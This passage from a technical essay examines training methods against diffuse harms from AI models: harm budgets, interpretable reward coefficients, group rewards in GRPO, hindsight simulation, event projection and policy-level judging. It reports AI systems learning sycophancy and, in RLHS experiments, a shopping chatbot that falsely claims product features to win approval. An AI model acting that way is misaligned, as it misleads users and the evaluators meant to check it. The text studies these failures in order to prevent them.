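A budget can also fail because the developer measures harm incorrectly. If a scorer overstates the harm rate by two percentage points and the budget is 5%, training will push the true rate down to 3%. If the error is larger than the budget, λ will keep rising because no model can meet the limit.

This happened in Han's experiments, which trained a small model that reads images and text. Han set a 10% limit on harmful answers and a 10% limit on refusals of harmless requests. The scorer's average refusal probability on harmless training requests was 18%, when the true rate was 2%. The penalty for refusing kept growing as a result, which made it harder to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. With the uncorrected scorer and separately standardized scores, the model gave harmful responses to 7.6% of test prompts. This fell to 4.8% when Han used labelled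 responses to correct the scores.

The correction took about 200 labels per question, but the harms were common and easy to recognise. Rare or subtle harms would need many more. The classifier in the earlier illustration wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. If a developer set a budget of 0.08% for flagged conversations, λ would keep rising even if the assistant did no harm.

Han also tested whether a fixed penalty could do as well as a budget. With a different scorer, the budget cut harmful responses from 12.2% to 7.6%. During that run, λ peaked at about 2 and settled at 1.42. Fixing λ at 2 from the start gave 8.1%, while fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%. This suggests a fixed penalty can work, but a developer may struggle to find the right value of λ without running the budget first. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from one training run. When Han repeated the comparison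 of training with and without the budget, the improvement ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points.

### Where the penalty enters the reward

A developer can apply the penalty through a separate cost model, as in Safe RLHF. For an additive harm, the penalty could be the classifier's probability that a reply contains undue reassurance, multiplied by the harm per such reply as measured in a trial. If that harm is 0.02 points, a reply with an 80% probability would lose 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 points. Raters would not need to judge how harmful the reassurance is.

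Developers can also build the whole reward from named items, each with a coefficient they can change. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them. A language model scored each response on every item and ranked the responses. The researchers then found the coefficients that best predicted the rankings from the scores.

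For one of their three models, Gemma 3 12B, the coefficient for sycophancy was positive, meaning that the model's rankings slightly favoured sycophancy even though it had ranked responses according to principles that discourage it. In an ordinary reward model, this preference would probably have been hidden among millions of parameters, but here the researchers could see the coefficient and make it negative. They then trained the models again and asked them to rate the same text after a user said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty made the ratings depend much less on the user's opinion, including for types of text that were not in the training data.

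Some dependence remained, partly because of errors in the sycophancy scores. Gaebler and colleagues also used a mild form of training, in which they chose the best response from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it. With reinforcement learning, the model might find responses that score well on all 89 items but are bad in a way none of them covers.

For an additive harm, the developer can subtract λh from the item's coefficient and update the coefficient if a later trial gives a different estimate. A fixed coefficient would not work for a harm that depends on frequency or history.

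The developer also has to decide whether to keep the existing coefficient. Suppose raters' choices give reassurance a coefficient of +0.02, and a trial implies a penalty of 0.02. If people's enjoyment of reassurance is a real benefit, the two cancel and the coefficient should be zero. If the raters were fooled by it, the developer should discard their +0.02 and use −0.02. A trial that measures loneliness can't settle which is right, because the question is whether the enjoyment should count.

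### Estimating marginal harm from noisy totals

Trials measure the total effect of many replies, and the average harm per reply can differ from the marginal harm, which is the harm one additional reply adds. Suppose the true harm is 0.01m² units, where m is the number of validating replies a user receives in a month, and users receive ten. A trial that compares ten replies with none would find 1.00 units of harm, or 0.10 per reply, but the tenth reply adds 0.19 units, almost twice the average.

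Comparing 9 replies with 10 would measure the marginal harm directly, but the difference between the groups would be only 0.19 instead of 1.00, so the trial would need about 28 times as many people to detect it. Comparing 5 replies with 15 gives a much larger difference of 2.00, or 0.20 per reply, which is close to the right answer. However, this trial would expose half the participants to more of a harmful behaviour than they would normally receive.

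Chance adds further uncertainty. In the earlier example with 20,000 people per group, the estimated harm per reassuring reply had a threefold range, so with λ at 20, the penalty could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03. If half the old policy's replies were reassuring, training at β = 100 would reduce that share to 27% with the lower penalty and 5% with the higher one. A developer who is unsure of the harm could train less strongly or run a larger trial.

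### Delay between training and measurement

Dai and colleagues' method and Han's method can both update λ throughout training because a model scores each response immediately. If the harm is loneliness after three months, the developer may get only one measurement per release, and a step size that works well with frequent updates can be far too large.

Suppose a harmful behaviour appears in 0.8% of replies, the budget is 0.5%, β is 10, and the developer fully retrains the model after each change to λ. With a step size of 50, λ goes from 0 to 0.15 and the rate drops to 0.18%. The next update returns λ to zero and the rate to 0.8%, and the cycle repeats, so the model is always either over budget or far under it. With a step size of 10, the rate falls to 0.59%, 0.54%, 0.52% and then 0.51%. But if each measurement takes three months, those four steps take a year.

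During training, the developer could use a faster measure, such as a classifier's count of reassuring replies at every step, and run occasional trials to update the estimate of how much harm each reply does. This works only while the relationship between reassurance and loneliness stays the same. If the model learns a new kind of reassurance that the classifier misses, the count will fall while the harm continues.

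### Choosing a price or a budget

Reward points have no natural unit, which makes λ hard to choose. Under the standard formula, a reply that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of comparisons. Setting λ at 20 therefore treats one standard deviation of loneliness for one user as equal to making each of 20 replies one point more appealing. Few people could say confidently whether this is right. The developer could ask users what trade-off they would accept, but their answers may depend on the wording of the question.

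A budget avoids this conversion, but its limit can be just as arbitrary. Once the model meets a limit of 0.5%, training stops reducing the harm, even if the model could reach 0.1% with almost no loss of helpfulness. When a harm is additive, the hundredth reassuring reply does as much damage as the first, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. A penalty on each response is usually better here because it keeps discouraging the behaviour as long as the harm exceeds the benefit.

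A budget makes more sense when harm rises sharply past some level, or when a regulator has set a limit. The budget should cap the harm itself, because the same number of replies can do very different amounts of damage. If a user who receives m validating replies suffers 0.01m² units of harm, ten people who receive one each suffer 0.10 units in total, while one person who receives all ten suffers 1.00. A limit on the share of validating replies would treat these two cases as equal.

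## Rewards computed over a batch of responses

A reward that stops a model from saying "buy" too often has to depend on several responses at once. GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, so it can compute such a *group reward*. But it also subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, which can cancel the group reward or reverse its effect.

Group rewards are a natural remedy for *homogenization*, where a model gives nearly everyone the same opinion on a question reasonable people disagree about.

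### How a slight majority becomes near unanimity

Ordinary preference training can cause homogenization on its own because it amplifies small leads in reward. Suppose 55% of raters prefer advice to buy a home and 45% prefer advice to rent. A reward model that learned this accurately would score "buy" 0.20 points higher. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, a policy that initially split its advice evenly would then say "buy" to 88% of couples at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20.

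*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites several studies in which the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made its outputs less diverse. In one study, models that had to pick at random tended to keep giving the same answer, and this got worse at every stage of the training.

Telling a model what mix of answers to give doesn't reliably fix this. Arabi and colleagues told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave "heads" a probability of 68%. The model usually understood such instructions. For five of six common families of distributions, it could correctly name the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time, but its samples were still far from the distributions it had described.

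### Distributional control

Researchers were training models towards a chosen mix of outputs before GRPO existed. In 2021, Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman published *distributional control*, a method that fine-tunes a model towards a target distribution over whole texts. According to Arabi and colleagues, the target can include a condition on what fraction of outputs have some attribute. For example, a developer could require that half of the replies to couples recommend buying.

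Many policies would meet that condition, and the developer would usually want the one closest to the old policy. That policy lowers the odds of every "buy" reply by the same factor, which is also the effect of deducting a fixed amount from each of their scores.

More recent methods use GRPO and make each response's reward depend on the other responses in its group. GAPO (2025) gives a response less reward when more of the group shares its answer. DARLING (2025) multiplies a response's quality score by how much its meaning differs from that of the others.

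### Why one score for the whole group teaches nothing

The simplest group reward scores the whole group on how well it matches the target distribution and gives that score to every response. Suppose a model writes five replies to the same couple, four saying "buy" and one saying "rent", when the developer wants an even split. The score can be the negative of the *total variation distance* between the actual and target distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares. Here the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3, so every response gets −0.3.

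GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, which is also −0.3, so all five advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help because it is zero too. When Arabi and colleagues tried this reward in a ten-step pilot run, the gradient was zero at every step.

They also tested a workaround. They drew 256 responses to a prompt, split them into four groups of 64, and subtracted the average of the four group scores from each group's score. The advantages were no longer zero, but the model barely learned. On most of the training distributions, the median distance to the target ended at 0.55, about where it had started.

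Every response in a group gets the same credit, so if a group contains too many "buy" replies, its "rent" replies lose reward too, even though they made the group better. Chance also affects the scores. If a model said "buy" exactly half the time overall, the share of "buy" replies in a typical group of 64 would still differ from half by about five percentage points.

This affects rare answers most. An answer that should appear 0.5% of the time will be missing from about 73% of groups of 64 responses. For some targets, a model that never gave such answers would score better on average than one that matched the target exactly.

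### The witness advantage

Each response therefore needs its own score, which should depend on whether the model gives that answer too often. Arabi and colleagues derive one from the squared distance between the model's shares and the target shares:

D = sum over all answers of (model's share − target share)²

If the model's share of an answer rises slightly, D changes at a rate of 2 × (model's share − target share). A reward that reduces D should therefore be the negative of this rate. The model's exact share is usually unknown, but the other responses in the group provide an estimate. This gives the *witness advantage*:

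A = 2 × (target share − share among the other responses)

The name comes from statistics, where a *witness function* shows where two distributions differ most.

In the example, each "buy" reply is compared with four others, three of which also say "buy", so its advantage is 2 × (0.50 − 0.75) = −0.5. The "rent" reply is compared with four replies that all say "buy", so its advantage is 2 × (0.50 − 0) = +1. GRPO then subtracts the mean of the five advantages, −0.2, which leaves −0.3 for each "buy" reply and +1.2 for the "rent" reply. Training therefore makes "rent" more likely, as intended.

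The count for each response has to exclude that response. Including it would make the share equal to a constant plus a scaled-down version of the share among the other responses. The constant doesn't affect training, but the scaling understates how much the model overuses its common answers, so the model would end up too concentrated on them.

Subtracting the mean causes a similar bias, which shrinks as the group grows. Suppose the developer wants 70% "buy" and 30% "rent". Training would settle at 77% "buy" with five responses per group and at 70.3% with 64. For groups of G responses, the total variation distance between the target distribution and the one training settles on is at most 1 / (G − 2).

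### Results on new distributions

Arabi and colleagues trained the same small model on 80 distributions from five families, such as biased coins and Poisson distributions, using groups of 64. They then tested it on 100 distributions from five other families. They measured error as *excess total variation*, the distance to the target beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance.

The median error fell by 36%, from 0.589 to 0.376. The best method without training, which used the right answer to adjust the model's randomness separately for each distribution, reached only 0.478. Supervised training on the target probabilities reached 0.406 but damaged the model's other abilities. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to 48%, and its score on a test of following instructions from 51% to 28%. With the witness advantage, neither score changed by more than two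 points.

The test prompts listed the valid answers, but the training prompts did not. When the researchers retrained the model on prompts that listed the answers, the error on new families fell by only 24%. The improvement seems real, but its size depends on details of the prompt.

The researchers also tested whether the reward must reflect how much the model overuses an answer or only whether it does. The simpler reward worked about as well for most distributions but failed for those with many rare answers. If only one response in a group gives a rare answer, that answer is treated as too rare whether its target share is 1% or 0.1%. With groups of 64, an answer that should appear 0.1% of the time would become more common until it reached about 1.1%. This could matter for opinions, since a developer may want a view held by one person in a thousand to appear in about 0.1% of responses rather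 than 1%.

In a separate run, the researchers trained on opinion questions and on drawing coloured balls from an urn, using prompts that described the mix of answers. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess error on new prompts of the same kinds, and 56% to 69% on prompts that gave only context, such as a respondent's country. The second test is closer to real use, because a couple asking about a house will not tell the assistant what share of other couples it should advise to buy. This training also lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

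### GRPO as a tournament

Subtracting the group's mean is harmless when each reward depends on only one response, but Gao and colleagues prove that it changes what the model learns when the reward depends on the group as a whole.

Suppose each response earns a bonus for the share of other responses in its group that give a different answer. If one response switches from "buy" to "rent" in a group full of "buy", its own bonus rises, and so do the others' bonuses, because each of them now differs from one response. An objective for the whole group should count both gains. But the others' gains also raise the group's mean reward, which GRPO subtracts from the response's reward, so GRPO penalizes the response for raising the others' bonuses. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament in which each response wins by beating the others in its group.

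The exact weight that GRPO gives to a response's effect on its K − 1 groupmates is −1 / (K − 1), when it should be +1. With a bonus for differing, a response adds as much to its groupmates' total bonus as to its own, so if each gain is one unit, the true total is 2. GRPO counts 1 − 1 / (K − 1) instead. The fraction of the bonus that it keeps is:

fraction kept = (K − 2) / (2 × (K − 1))

This is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it stays below 1/2 at any group size.

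For some rewards, the developer can make up the loss by raising the bonus. Groups of four need three times the bonus, and groups of 32 need slightly more than double. Raising the bonus doesn't help groups of two, because its effect there is always zero. For rewards that multiply quality by difference, such as DARLING's, a larger bonus can't fully make up the loss at any group size.

### Why GRPO drifts to the majority answer

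The same error can stop a model from matching a target distribution. Suppose a panel of financial advisers splits 70–30 in favour of buying, and the developer wants the model to reflect this. Gao and colleagues give each response this reward:

reward = 2 × target share of its answer − share of the other responses that agree with it

The average of this reward is highest when the model matches the target exactly. But in a group of two, responses that agree get the same reward, so they give GRPO no training signal. When the responses differ, neither gets the agreement penalty, so "buy" gets 1.4 and "rent" gets 0.6. Training therefore always favors "buy", until the model says "buy" to everyone.

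Larger groups help surprisingly little. The formulas in the proof give the following shares of "buy" at which training would settle when the target is 70%:

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the reward above | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| GRPO with the witness advantage | 100% | 80% | 73% |
| Team-GRPO | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The witness advantage does better in larger groups because it counts agreement twice, which makes up for most of what GRPO cancels. It fails completely in groups of two, where it produces the same advantages as the other reward.

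### The Team-GRPO correction

*Team-GRPO*, the method in the last row, gives each response credit for its effect on the whole group:

advantage = K × (group's average reward − average reward without this response)

This is a form of difference reward. Suppose a group of four contains three "buy" replies and one "rent", with the same 70–30 target. Each "buy" earns 1.4 − 0.67 = 0.73 and the "rent" earns 0.6, so the average is 0.7. Ordinary GRPO then gives each "buy" an advantage of +0.03 and the "rent" −0.10, which pushes the model towards "buy" even though 75% of the replies are already "buy", above the 70% target.

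Without the "rent" reply, three identical "buy" replies would earn 0.4 each, so the average would fall from 0.7 to 0.4. The "rent" reply therefore gets 4 × 0.3 = +1.2. Without one of the "buy" replies, the average would rise to 0.8, so each "buy" gets 4 × (−0.1) = −0.4. The correction reverses the direction of training for this group.

When a reward compares pairs of responses, the correction needs only extra arithmetic because the comparisons already exist. If a judge has to assess the whole group, it must make an extra judgement for each response left out. Groups of two need special treatment because the one remaining response has nothing to differ from. Gao and colleagues estimate the missing value from the rest of the batch.

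### Matching survey answers

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and the distribution of answers to them in many countries. They prompted Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. After 200 training steps, they compared its answers to new questions with the real survey results, measuring the error as the squared distance D.

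The untrained model had an error of 0.20. GRPO with two responses per question raised it to 0.49, while Team-GRPO with the same number of responses lowered it to 0.08. GRPO training also raised the share of test items on which at least 90% of the model's answers were identical, from 17% to 97%. Gao and colleagues had predicted this collapse from the theory.

GRPO made the model worse than no training only when it used groups of two. With groups of four or eight, its error was 0.18, slightly lower than the untrained model's but more than twice Team-GRPO's. Training with the witness advantage gave an error of 0.10 with groups of four and 0.07 with groups of eight, where it was about as good as Team-GRPO.

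Even the best results were far from a perfect match. Team-GRPO in groups of two reduced the average total variation distance only from 0.33 to 0.24. Some of the remaining distance may be noise, since the researchers drew just 32 answers per question.

### Better single answers, fewer different ones

The researchers also trained the model on open-ended requests, with a reward that multiplied each response's quality by how much it differed from the others. They tested it on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers to the same prompt are meaningfully different.

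With groups of two, GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers from 4.3 to 2.7 but raised the quality score of the first answer from 7.6 to 9.0. Someone who compared one answer from each model would have concluded that GRPO had improved the model. Team-GRPO averaged 4.6 distinct answers, but its first-answer quality was 8.5, about half a point lower than GRPO's.

One test prompt was a request for the single best first phone for a teenager. After GRPO training, the model recommended the same phone in seven of ten answers and named three phones in total, compared with six after Team-GRPO training. Any of these phones might suit a particular teenager, but a model used by millions of families could noticeably shift the market by recommending the same one most of the time.

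Increasing the weight on difference made GRPO worse in groups of two. The reward multiplies quality by difference, so when two responses differ a lot, a larger weight magnifies the gap in reward between the better and the worse one. The model then moves even faster towards the answer it was already most likely to give.

### Two other ways to share credit

Most group rewards are designed to improve a model's performance rather than prevent a social harm. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to teach mathematical reasoning. It measures how similar a group's solutions are in meaning, then gives each solution credit for how much the group's diversity would fall without it. It adds this credit after GRPO has subtracted the mean reward, so it avoids the sign error. Gao and colleagues show that this credit matches their correction.

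SetPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. This suggests that variety can help a model find better answers as well as more of them, at least when a computer can check which are correct. However, SetPO has no target shares. If a developer used it on housing advice, it might reward two differently worded arguments for buying, and the model might never produce one for renting.

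*ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) deals with responses that contain several suggestions. If a user asks for three places to visit near Seattle, three national parks are a poor set for someone who dislikes the outdoors, even if each park is popular. Replacing one with a factory tour makes it more likely that the user will like at least one suggestion. Ordinary GRPO gives every suggestion in the response the same reward, so a strong suggestion also raises the reward for weak ones.

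ShapE-GRPO divides a set's reward among its suggestions using the *Shapley value*, the average amount that a suggestion adds when the suggestions join the set in random order. Suppose a user rates three suggestions 5, 4 and 3, and the set is worth as much as its best suggestion. The Shapley values are then 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to the set's value of 5. In a test on film recommendations that used people's viewing histories, ShapE-GRPO averaged a rating of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for GRPO.

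When the harm is homogenized opinions, presenting the alternatives in one response may be better than varying the advice between users. If every couple hears a fair case for both renting and buying, chance doesn't decide which side they hear. But a reward for the best suggestion in a set would not ensure that the two cases were equally strong, and some users want a recommendation rather than a list.

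### From one prompt to many users

In all these experiments, the responses in a group answer the same prompt, whereas homogenization happens across many users who ask different things. Suppose half of all couples who ask for housing advice would clearly be better off buying and the other half renting, and the model gives each couple the right advice. The overall split is even, so no frequency-dependent harm occurs. But a reward for an even split on each prompt would train the model to give every couple the wrong advice half the time.

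A developer could instead compare each reply with the replies to other couples in the same training batch. If 80% of those replies say "buy", the witness advantage is −0.6 for "buy" and +0.6 for "rent". When a couple should clearly buy, raters might score a reply two points higher for saying so, which outweighs the difference of 1.2. When the choice is nearly a toss-up, the group reward would determine the advice. The model would then change its advice where doing so lowers the raters' score least.

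This version would also avoid GRPO's sign error, because the share is calculated from replies to other prompts and a response therefore cannot affect the rewards of the others in its own group. But neither Arabi and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested it. The developer needs a classifier to sort free-form advice into "buy", "rent" and "it depends", whereas the survey experiments used short lists of answers. The training batch also has to resemble the people who use the model. If it contains too many wealthy couples, an even split in training could become very uneven after release.

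Shapira and colleagues noted that an even total can also hide sycophancy. The developer would therefore need to calculate the shares separately for couples who lean each way and check that neither group hears only its own view.

A training batch also contains no record of time. A model might match its target on average over a year but advise almost everyone to buy during a housing boom, when that advice would do the most to raise prices. To prevent this, the developer would have to measure shares in recent deployment logs and update the reward as those shares change.

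### Choosing the target

The opinion experiments had a ready-made target because surveys had recorded what people in each country said. For advice about housing, a developer could aim for an even split (50% "buy"), public opinion (perhaps 80%) or expert opinion (perhaps 60%). Neither the witness advantage nor Team-GRPO helps the developer choose among these targets.

Matching public opinion would be a mistake on factual questions. If 30% of adults hold a false belief about a vaccine, a model that matched public opinion would mislead 30% of the people who asked. Gao and colleagues warn that a model trained this way reproduces a population's disagreements, so developers should choose the population carefully. Developers also have to decide which questions are open, and people may disagree about that as much as about the answers.

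A model that samples its opinions may also contradict itself. A couple who ask twice could be told to buy on Monday and to rent on Tuesday, with equal confidence each time. This is fine for a simulated survey respondent, but it would make an adviser seem unreliable. The developer could keep advice consistent for each user while varying it between users, but chance would then determine which couples were always told to buy.

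These experiments show that a developer can change how often a model gives an answer, but none measured harm to people, so they don't show whether anyone is better off. The squared distance counts a share 20 points off as four times as bad as one 10 points off, which is mathematically convenient but may be wrong for house prices or public opinion. Basing a group reward on measured harm would require the kind of city-level trial described earlier.

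## Asking the judge to look beyond the single response

Group rewards need several responses at once. A developer can instead score one response at a time but give the judge, whether a person or a model, more to consider before it picks a score. For example, the judge could first see what happened to the user, or consider everyone who might send the same message. The judge then considers long-term effects, although training still optimizes one response at a time.

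### Rating a conversation after its outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a form of hindsight feedback that uses simulated outcomes. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. Training has five steps:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot, which can see a table of each product's features. The customer can't see the table.
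2. The customer buys one of three products, or nothing.
3. A language model acting as a *world model* simulates the outcome. For example, the customer might find that the new television has only 4K resolution.
4. An evaluator looks at two such conversations and their outcomes, and picks the better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices with the usual methods.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the evaluator has to predict the outcome, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction. If the chatbot falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K resolution, the evaluator expects a happy customer and approves. Training then makes such claims more common. In RLHS, the world model can determine the outcome from the product table without reading the conversation, so a false claim doesn't make the outcome look better.

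This argument holds even if the world model makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly labels one television in ten as faulty. The ratings become noisier, but nothing the chatbot tells the customer affects which televisions the world model gets wrong, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for exploiting the errors.

Liang and colleagues also prove that an evaluator who sees further ahead judges more accurately. If the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, the consequences still missing from a comparison are worth at most

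γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. Suppose each step is a week, γ is 0.9, and the rewards differ by at most 1. After four weeks, the missing consequences could be worth up to 5.9 units. After a year they could still be worth 0.04, twice the harm of the undue reassurance in the earlier quarrel example. This is a worst case, but it suggests that an evaluator who wants to rank two replies by a very small harm may need to see a long way ahead.

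### The shopping experiments

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The researchers scored the customer's outcome as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature. A suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

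When the researchers used RL to train Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average score for the purchase fell to −0.71. At least 71% of them must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Something similar but less extreme may have happened with GPT-4o, where a reward based on users' ratings probably encouraged flattery.

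Hindsight feedback raised the average purchase score to 0.18, a large improvement but only slightly better than buying nothing. Satisfaction was 0.41. When the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes, the score was 0.12. This supports the claim that an inaccurate world model can still be useful, at least when it has access to a product table.

Those results came from *partial hindsight*, in which the evaluator learns only limited facts about the outcome, such as whether the chosen product meets the customer's requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, the evaluator has full information, including about the products the customer didn't buy. The difference matters because a customer can be satisfied with a bad deal. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight named only a $950 model, although a $770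 one also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model and would have had no reason to complain, because it met the requirement.

Oracle hindsight is easy to provide in a simulated shop but much harder elsewhere. Someone who stays in a job on an assistant's advice may be content with it and never learn what the other job would have been like.

### Testing hindsight with people

Liang and colleagues tested the chatbots on 200 online participants in the United States, randomly assigning each to a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants chose what to ask from a short menu, saw replies generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met their requirement.

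| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed about equally good until people learned what they had bought. Ratings collected at the end of the conversation would have missed a difference of more than one point.

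This is good evidence that delayed ratings can correct a misleading first impression. However, participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase, and the harm was easy to recognise once they had the facts. A user could not learn from any single fact that an assistant had been slightly too reassuring for a year.

The evidence that simulated evaluators can replace people is also limited. In another study, 30 people compared the chatbots in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. But that result is consistent with a true agreement rate of only about 75%. A diffuse harm might shift people's choices by half a percentage point, which is far too little for this test to detect.

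The shopping chatbot also became slightly less sycophantic on a separate benchmark. A change in the user's stated preference altered 66.7% of its responses after this training, compared with 68.5% before training and 70.0% after training on immediate feedback. However, a chatbot that has learned not to invent product features may still validate a user's account of a quarrel.

### Outcomes that depend on the conversation

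There is no product table to consult for a quarrel, so the world model may have to use the assistant's reply to predict what will happen. The reply can then influence the prediction. An eloquent argument for ending a friendship might persuade the user and also bias the world model's prediction in favor of ending it.

A developer could partly avoid this by using two models. The first reads the conversation and predicts what the user will do, such as sending an angry message or calling the friend. The second is given only that action and predicts its consequences, so a persuasive reply can't make it overestimate how well the angry message would turn out. But this misses any harm that comes from the changed belief alone. If the user does nothing that week but trusts people a little less, the second model has no action to evaluate.

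### Projecting chains of events

Advice can also affect people outside the conversation. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict these effects by having a language model generate chains of later events.

The model takes the user's prompt and a draft response and generates events that the advice might cause, then events that might follow from those, one level at a time. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether the event would happen within days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth, or when every event at the current level is unlikely.

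The method then ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps the highest-ranked ones. For each, a model identifies the affected groups, such as small business owners or rural communities, and writes feedback from their point of view. The assistant revises its response using this feedback and a summary of the most important events.

These searches are slow because the number of possible events multiplies at each level. If each event leads to five more, four levels contain 780 events. The researchers also trained the assistant on the revised responses so that it wouldn't need to search each time. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The revised response was the preferred one in each pair.

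In one demonstration, an engineer asked for software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily adjust the engine to pass it. The first response explained how to build it. The model then predicted an investigation and a public outcry, and its revised response advised strongly against the plan. The request was based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, with the names and dates removed. The model may still have recognised the scandal from its training data, so the example is weak evidence that it can predict new events.

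### How well event projection worked

To test whether models could recognise less obvious harms, Sun and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100 prompts about subjects such as education, work and relationships, and human annotators checked them. The prompts contained nothing openly harmful, but following a model's advice could lead to harm later. Event projection improved accuracy at identifying the harmful prompts by over 20%.

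That result may overstate how well the method works. Before the annotators labelled a prompt, a language model wrote possible long-term consequences for them to check. The labels therefore came from a process much like the one under test. The task was also only to recognise risky prompts, and success at that doesn't show that the assistant would give better advice.

The researchers tested the revised responses on 100 prompts from each of three existing safety benchmarks, with GPT-4o choosing the better of two responses to each prompt. They compared event projection with several other methods, including *multi-agent debate*, in which copies of a model discuss each other's answers. When an uncensored Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters wrote the responses and GPT-4o mini predicted the events, event projection beat debate on 92%, 76% and 54% of the prompts in the three benchmarks. When GPT-4o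 mini did both jobs, the figures were 99%, 61% and 50%.

The last figure is weak evidence. Event projection won 50 comparisons, lost 39 and tied the rest, a lead that chance could easily produce. That benchmark hides harmful requests inside long stories, which made the consequences harder to predict. After training with DPO, the assistant still did better than the alternatives, but ties were more common. On one benchmark, the assistant tied 61% of its comparisons with a model trained on self-criticism.

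Most of these prompts asked for help with obvious wrongdoing, so the win rates are weak evidence about diffuse harms. The models were also small or are now old, and a current model might predict events better. When the researchers classified the errors in the predicted chains, 71.6% were mistakes about causation. Nobody followed the advice in real life, so GPT-4o could judge only whether a response seemed safer.

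Even a correct prediction did not always help. One user asked how long a cousin should wait in the car during a robbery. The feedback identified the people who would be harmed, but the revised response still recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

The main problem for diffuse harms is how the method selects events. If undue reassurance ends a friendship for one user in a thousand, the model would probably label that event unlikely, the same label it would give to something that happens to one user in a million. More frequent effects, such as feeling a little more suspicious of a friend, would count as low severity. The ranking favours events that are likely and severe, so it could discard both the rare lost friendships and the common mild suspicion.

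### Judging a reply as a policy

A judge could instead ask what would follow if everyone who sent this message got this answer. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. Anthropic's reason is that so many people send Claude messages that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices".

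Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should usually answer. But it should refuse more dangerous tasks even if only one user in a million could use its help to harm others. The exercise is mainly about misuse, in which a few people do serious harm.

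The same approach can help with the quarrel. Suppose 1,000 people send that message. Of these, 950 have had an ordinary bad week, and a little extra reassurance benefits each by 0.03 units. The other 50 are withdrawing from their friends, and the same reassurance harms each by one unit. The total effect is 28.5 − 50 = −21.5. A judge who considered all 1,000 people would therefore look for a better reply than the one they would approve if they imagined only a typical sender.

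Anthropic also addresses diffuse harms more directly, warning that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. Anthropic wants to avoid excessive dependence and a "homogenization of views", but accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", which is close to what a hindsight rating measures. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but a student who wants to improve may not be.

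OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains the need to minimize harm by noting that "any system that interacts with hundreds of millions of users" carries risks. That is a reason to have rules, but it doesn't show a judge how to score a reply that is harmless on its own but harmful across many interactions. An August 2026 update to the *Model Spec*, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which may help with sycophancy in single replies.

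There seems to be no published test that isolates the effect of policy-level judging on training. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic intends its constitution to be "a useful artifact for training", but that intention is not evidence of an effect. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, a LessWrong post, calls for more evidence on whether and how the document improved apparent alignment. A suitable test would train two copies of a model with judges that differ only in whether they are instructed to judge at the policy level, then compare how often each copy over-validates users.

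An instruction may not be enough. In the work by Gaebler and colleagues described earlier, one model's rankings slightly favoured sycophancy even though its instructions included principles against it.

### When imagining everyone gives the wrong answer

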